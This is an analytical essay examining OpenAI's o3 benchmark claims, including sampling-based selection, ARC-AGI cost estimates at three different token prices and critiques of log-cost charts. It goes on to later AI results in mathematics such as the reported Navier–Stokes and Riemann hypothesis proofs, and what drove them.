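*OpenAI's o3* described the December rating of 2727 as the result of a vote among an undisclosed number of samples. The February paper gives a rating of 2724 for an early version of o3, so close that OpenAI presumably used much the same method for both. An appendix shows that o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem and that OpenAI submitted the ten ranked highest by a learned scoring function.

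The ranking made a large difference on some problems. On one problem rated 2300 for difficulty, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first.

OpenAI gave no rating for o3 with a single sample. Its results for earlier systems give some idea of what selection is worth.

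| System | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi (o1 with extra training on programming) | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with selection among many samples | 2214 |
| o3 (early version), with selection among 1,162 samples | 2724 |

Selection raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by about 400 points. o3 rated another 510 points higher, and both systems used selection, so a large part of o3's improvement must have come from better training.

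OpenAI emphasised that o3 no longer needed the elaborate hand-written strategy used for o1-ioi. In some cases o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the faster program it would submit. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi had competed under the same rules as the students and scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer version of o3. Even without a hand-written strategy, it still generated 1,024 programs per problem, and it submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

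### LiveCodeBench Pro and medal thresholds

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that language models had overtaken elite programmers. The group, which included olympiad medallists, collected 584 contest problems, capturing new ones before solutions appeared online. They did not test o3. The best model they tested was o4-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model released alongside o3. It was rated 2116 with one attempt and no tools, while OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini. Every model scored zero on problems rated above 3000.

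o3's own results on problems that hard were not much better. Going by the ratings in OpenAI's table, o3 solved 3 of the 22 problems above 3000, and only about 1% of its individual programs for those problems were correct. With a single attempt at each, it would most likely have scored zero as well. The two sets of results are therefore more consistent than they look, and the dispute is largely about whether a thousand attempts should count.

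Zheng and colleagues looked into this with a weaker setting of o4-mini, whose rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They suspected that tool access explained most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. Selection from a much larger pool of samples, as with o3, could also explain part of it.

They also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made far fewer mistakes in writing the code than the people did, but more in the underlying idea. Models in general did well on problems that known techniques can solve and badly on those that require one unexpected observation. This limits what we can infer from a rating of 2727, because a person with that rating would usually perform more evenly across the two kinds of problem.

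*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) was more favourable to the models. It reported medal-level scores for o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on past problems from the IOI and the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest. A live contest would be a better test, because old problems may have been in the models' training data.

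## What the results cost, and whether the pace continued

ARC-AGI is the easiest of the three benchmarks to put a cost on because ARC Prize published the number of tokens that December o3 used on its puzzles. Even so, the estimated cost of the most expensive run rose from about $3,400 per puzzle to about $34,000, then fell to $4,560, although the token count stayed the same.

### Three prices for the same tokens

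OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of its tests using the price of another OpenAI model. It first estimated that the 400 public tasks, with 6 samples each, cost $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, so the rate was about $60 per million, the price of o1. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million.

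The table below shows the cost of the 100 semi-private tasks at each price. The December version of o3 used 33.5 million tokens on them with 6 samples per task and 5.7 billion with 1,024 samples.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $60 (o1) | $20 | $3,420 |
| About $600 (o1-pro) | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

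The o1-pro price led to headlines such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, Mike Knoop of ARC Prize said o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute involved. This reason is doubtful because the token counts already include every sample. If o1-pro's price partly covers extra attempts that the user never sees, applying it to o3's tokens counts that work twice. Knoop did say the figure was only a proxy.

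The o3-pro price is probably the best of the three, because o3-pro is the model most similar to December o3. But it is still a retail price for a different model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the run cost the company.

The cost in ARC Prize's current table for the public tasks with 6 samples, $66,772 or $167 per task, looks wrong. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $8,900, or $22 per task. The listed figure matches the o1-pro price, so ARC Prize seems to have missed this row when it updated the other three.

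ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. At the o3-pro price, December o3 cost about five times as much as a person when it used 6 samples per task, and about 900 times as much when it used 1,024. The 76 or so puzzles it solved with 6 samples cost about $35 each, and the 12 more it solved with the extra samples cost about $38,000 each.

Much of that money may not have improved o3's score. Brown noted in his Stanford slides that taking the most common answer from many samples raised the score of an earlier model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but that this method stops helping before 100 samples. If the same was true of o3, it could have scored about 87% for a tenth of the price. ARC Prize reported no results between 6 and 1,024 samples, so its data don't show whether it was.

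### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that many people had misread the charts for o1 and o3. The charts plotted the score against the cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplied the cost by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that the cost has to grow exponentially to keep the score rising at a constant rate, although the line looks like steady progress.

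Ord pointed out that brute force produces the same pattern. In an experiment he cited, researchers ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer. The models' scores also rose in nearly straight lines over the middle of the range. Because o1 had taken so long to develop, Ord guessed that it did better than brute force, but he thought OpenAI's published data gave little evidence of this.

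Ord complained more specifically that the ARC-AGI chart for o3 did not compare o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times as much computing as the low-compute version of o1, and the expensive one more than 1,000 times as much. Epoch AI's best estimate was that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and Ord added that computing itself gets about 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 4 a year, so a thousandfold drop would take five years. Ord therefore saw the high score as "where 5 years of progress should take us", which OpenAI had reached early by paying more.

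The argument works well against the 87.5% score but less well against the 75.7%. If the cheaper run cost ten times as much as o1, the same arithmetic gives a head start of under two years, and o3's score was more than double o1's. Ord thought o3 probably did better than o1 for the same money, although OpenAI's training on the puzzles made it hard to be sure. He also acknowledged that his fourfold rate is uncertain, because it comes from trends in training, and the cost of running reasoning models may fall at a different rate.

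### How often spending can rise

Mowshowitz thought much of the gain from o1 to o3 came from spending over $1,000 on a task, and wrote on his blog, thezvi, that "you can't pull that trick that many more times in a row". Few tasks are worth $10,000 for one slow answer, especially an unreliable one. He therefore expected the next jump of this size to take substantially longer, unless o3 sped up OpenAI's research.

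Mowshowitz also quoted Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, complaining that people worried about o3's costs were ignoring how quickly such costs fall. Mowshowitz agreed that they would fall. But cheaper tokens mostly make the previous result affordable. If each new jump in performance takes ten times as many tokens and the price of a token falls by three quarters each year, the bill for one jump a year still grows two and a half times annually.

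In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separated two reasons for the rise in test-time compute. A model may use more compute because it is doing a job that would also have taken a person longer, in which case the cost stays the same as a fraction of what a person would charge. Or it may use more on the same job, and only this kind of increase has to stop soon, because it pushes the cost towards the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

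December o3's extra samples on ARC-AGI are a clear case of the second kind, since they raised the cost from 5 times a person's to 900 times on the same puzzles. Greenblatt suspected that most progress during 2025 was of the first kind. This is an informed guess, as he drew his charts with invented data to explain the idea. A reader suggested checking whether costs were growing faster than the length of the tasks models could complete, which seems like the right test.

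### Brown on measuring cost

Brown has come to agree with a large part of Ord's criticism. In the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that single-number benchmark scores hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. Ord had asked for much the same thing, but also required that the old and new models overlap in cost. OpenAI's headline scores for o3 in December 2024 would not have met this standard, particularly the FrontierMath bar, whose shading was unexplained.

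Brown's slides apply the idea to safety tests, which measure whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Brown wrote that developers typically run these tests on budgets under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. A model might look safe on the smaller budget but not on the larger one. He wanted testers to project how the results would change with more test-time compute, but he admitted that this is hard for long tasks, because the only sure way to find out what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month.

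He also treated high costs as a useful warning. A capability that costs $1 million today "might cost $100 next year", he wrote, so expensive runs give people time to prepare for what will soon be cheap. That ten-thousandfold drop would take between six and seven years at Ord's rate. Brown was giving an illustration rather than an estimate, but the speed of the drop matters a lot to his argument, because one year's warning calls for very different preparations than six years' would.

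### Counting the three months

Brown and Jason Wei presented o3 as three months' progress, and 99 days did separate the o1 and o3 announcements. The researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, objected that this compared the models at different stages of development. OpenAI had held o1 back for safety testing before announcing it, but announced o3 before that testing. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months, which he still found "scary fast".

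The public waited longer for o3, which was released 117 days after the December announcement and 216 days, or about seven months, after the o1 preview. This comparison is also imperfect, because the released o3 was a different model from the one announced in December. Four to five months is probably the most reasonable figure for judging how fast OpenAI's research was moving.

Wei, who predicted that progress would be much faster than under the old method, worked on these models at OpenAI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, wrote in a passage that Willison reproduced that techniques like o3's meant scaling was continuing, and "if anything the curve has steepened". Clark had no reason to flatter a competitor's model, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, needs investors to believe that more computing will keep producing better AI. His statement, like Brown's, included no benchmark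 or date.

### Results since o3

The next big result from Brown's team came in July 2025, seven months after the o3 announcement. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. This was a significant gain, because earlier in the year a sceptic had doubted that a high FrontierMath score was much evidence of an ability to write proofs.

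Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours, but that the new model was also more efficient with its thinking. He credited new techniques for training on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt thought some of the key advances behind the result were probably ways to make productive use of much more computing relative to what a person would cost, so he considered the result a likely exception to his view of 2025. Both accounts could be true, but they have different implications for how much of the gain OpenAI could repeat without spending more.

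Several results in 2026 were surprisingly cheap. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. EPRINC (2026), an energy-policy research group reporting second-hand, said the disproof took about 32 hours and $1,000. In August Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported that OpenAI had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, all with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

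That month Anthropic also reported that a model had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, using 31 million tokens. The December 2024 version of o3 had used slightly more than that on 100 coloured-grid puzzles, in the cheaper of its two runs.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its system had proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

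The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of agents (copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages) to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

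The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The proof therefore probably cost more than the prize, which OpenAI said it did not intend to claim. The total comes to only about 13 million tokens per agent, while the larger o3 run in December 2024 used 57 million per puzzle.

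Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that Brown called it a "very expensive process" and added that the cost of running AI tends to drop as companies become more efficient. Krier had given the same reply in 2024.

OpenAI spent over a thousand times as much on this one problem as it cost to run o3 on a grid puzzle in December, so there was more room to raise spending than Mowshowitz expected. But mathematicians had worked on the problem for whole careers, so this looks more like Greenblatt's larger task than like paying more for the same one. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to billions of dollars per problem, which very few questions could justify.

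OpenAI's researchers also contributed to the result by choosing where to put the agents and passing useful ideas from one group to another. The rumour they had heard turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution followed a similar method, although OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about its origins. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

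### The Riemann hypothesis

In his slides, Brown had asked how much people would pay in test-time compute for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that a proof followed within months. Alpöge announced it on 20 November, having written it with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It was about 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and by the next day it had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean.

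Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that a forecasting site was still predicting 2035 just before the announcement. He thought the forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier, since many don't keep their numbers up to date, but nowhere near 2026. Alpöge said he found the starting idea and guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

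Nobody has answered Brown's question about the price. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, and argued that the amount was central to understanding how the proof was possible.

### What drove the progress

By any ordinary standard, AI progress in mathematics did not slow down after o3. In under two years, AI went from a quarter of FrontierMath to the most famous open problem in the subject. The rate of progress is harder to measure. An olympiad medal, a fluid singularity and a theorem about primes have no common scale, so they can't show whether a jump the size of o3's came every three months or every nine. Companies also chose which successes to announce, mostly without saying how many attempts failed.

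The results also don't separate the causes that Brown and his critics disagreed about. Between o3 and the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI trained better models, let them work for longer, ran thousands of them together and gave them tools. The cheap results are the best evidence that the progress did not come from spending alone. A model that settles a decades-old conjecture for about $1,000 is almost certainly better, at the same budget, than one that needed $456,000 to solve 87 or 88 grid puzzles. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to interpret because the model, the number of agents and the budget all changed at once. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI would have to give an older model the same 130 billion tokens, and the new one a much smaller budget, and compare the results.
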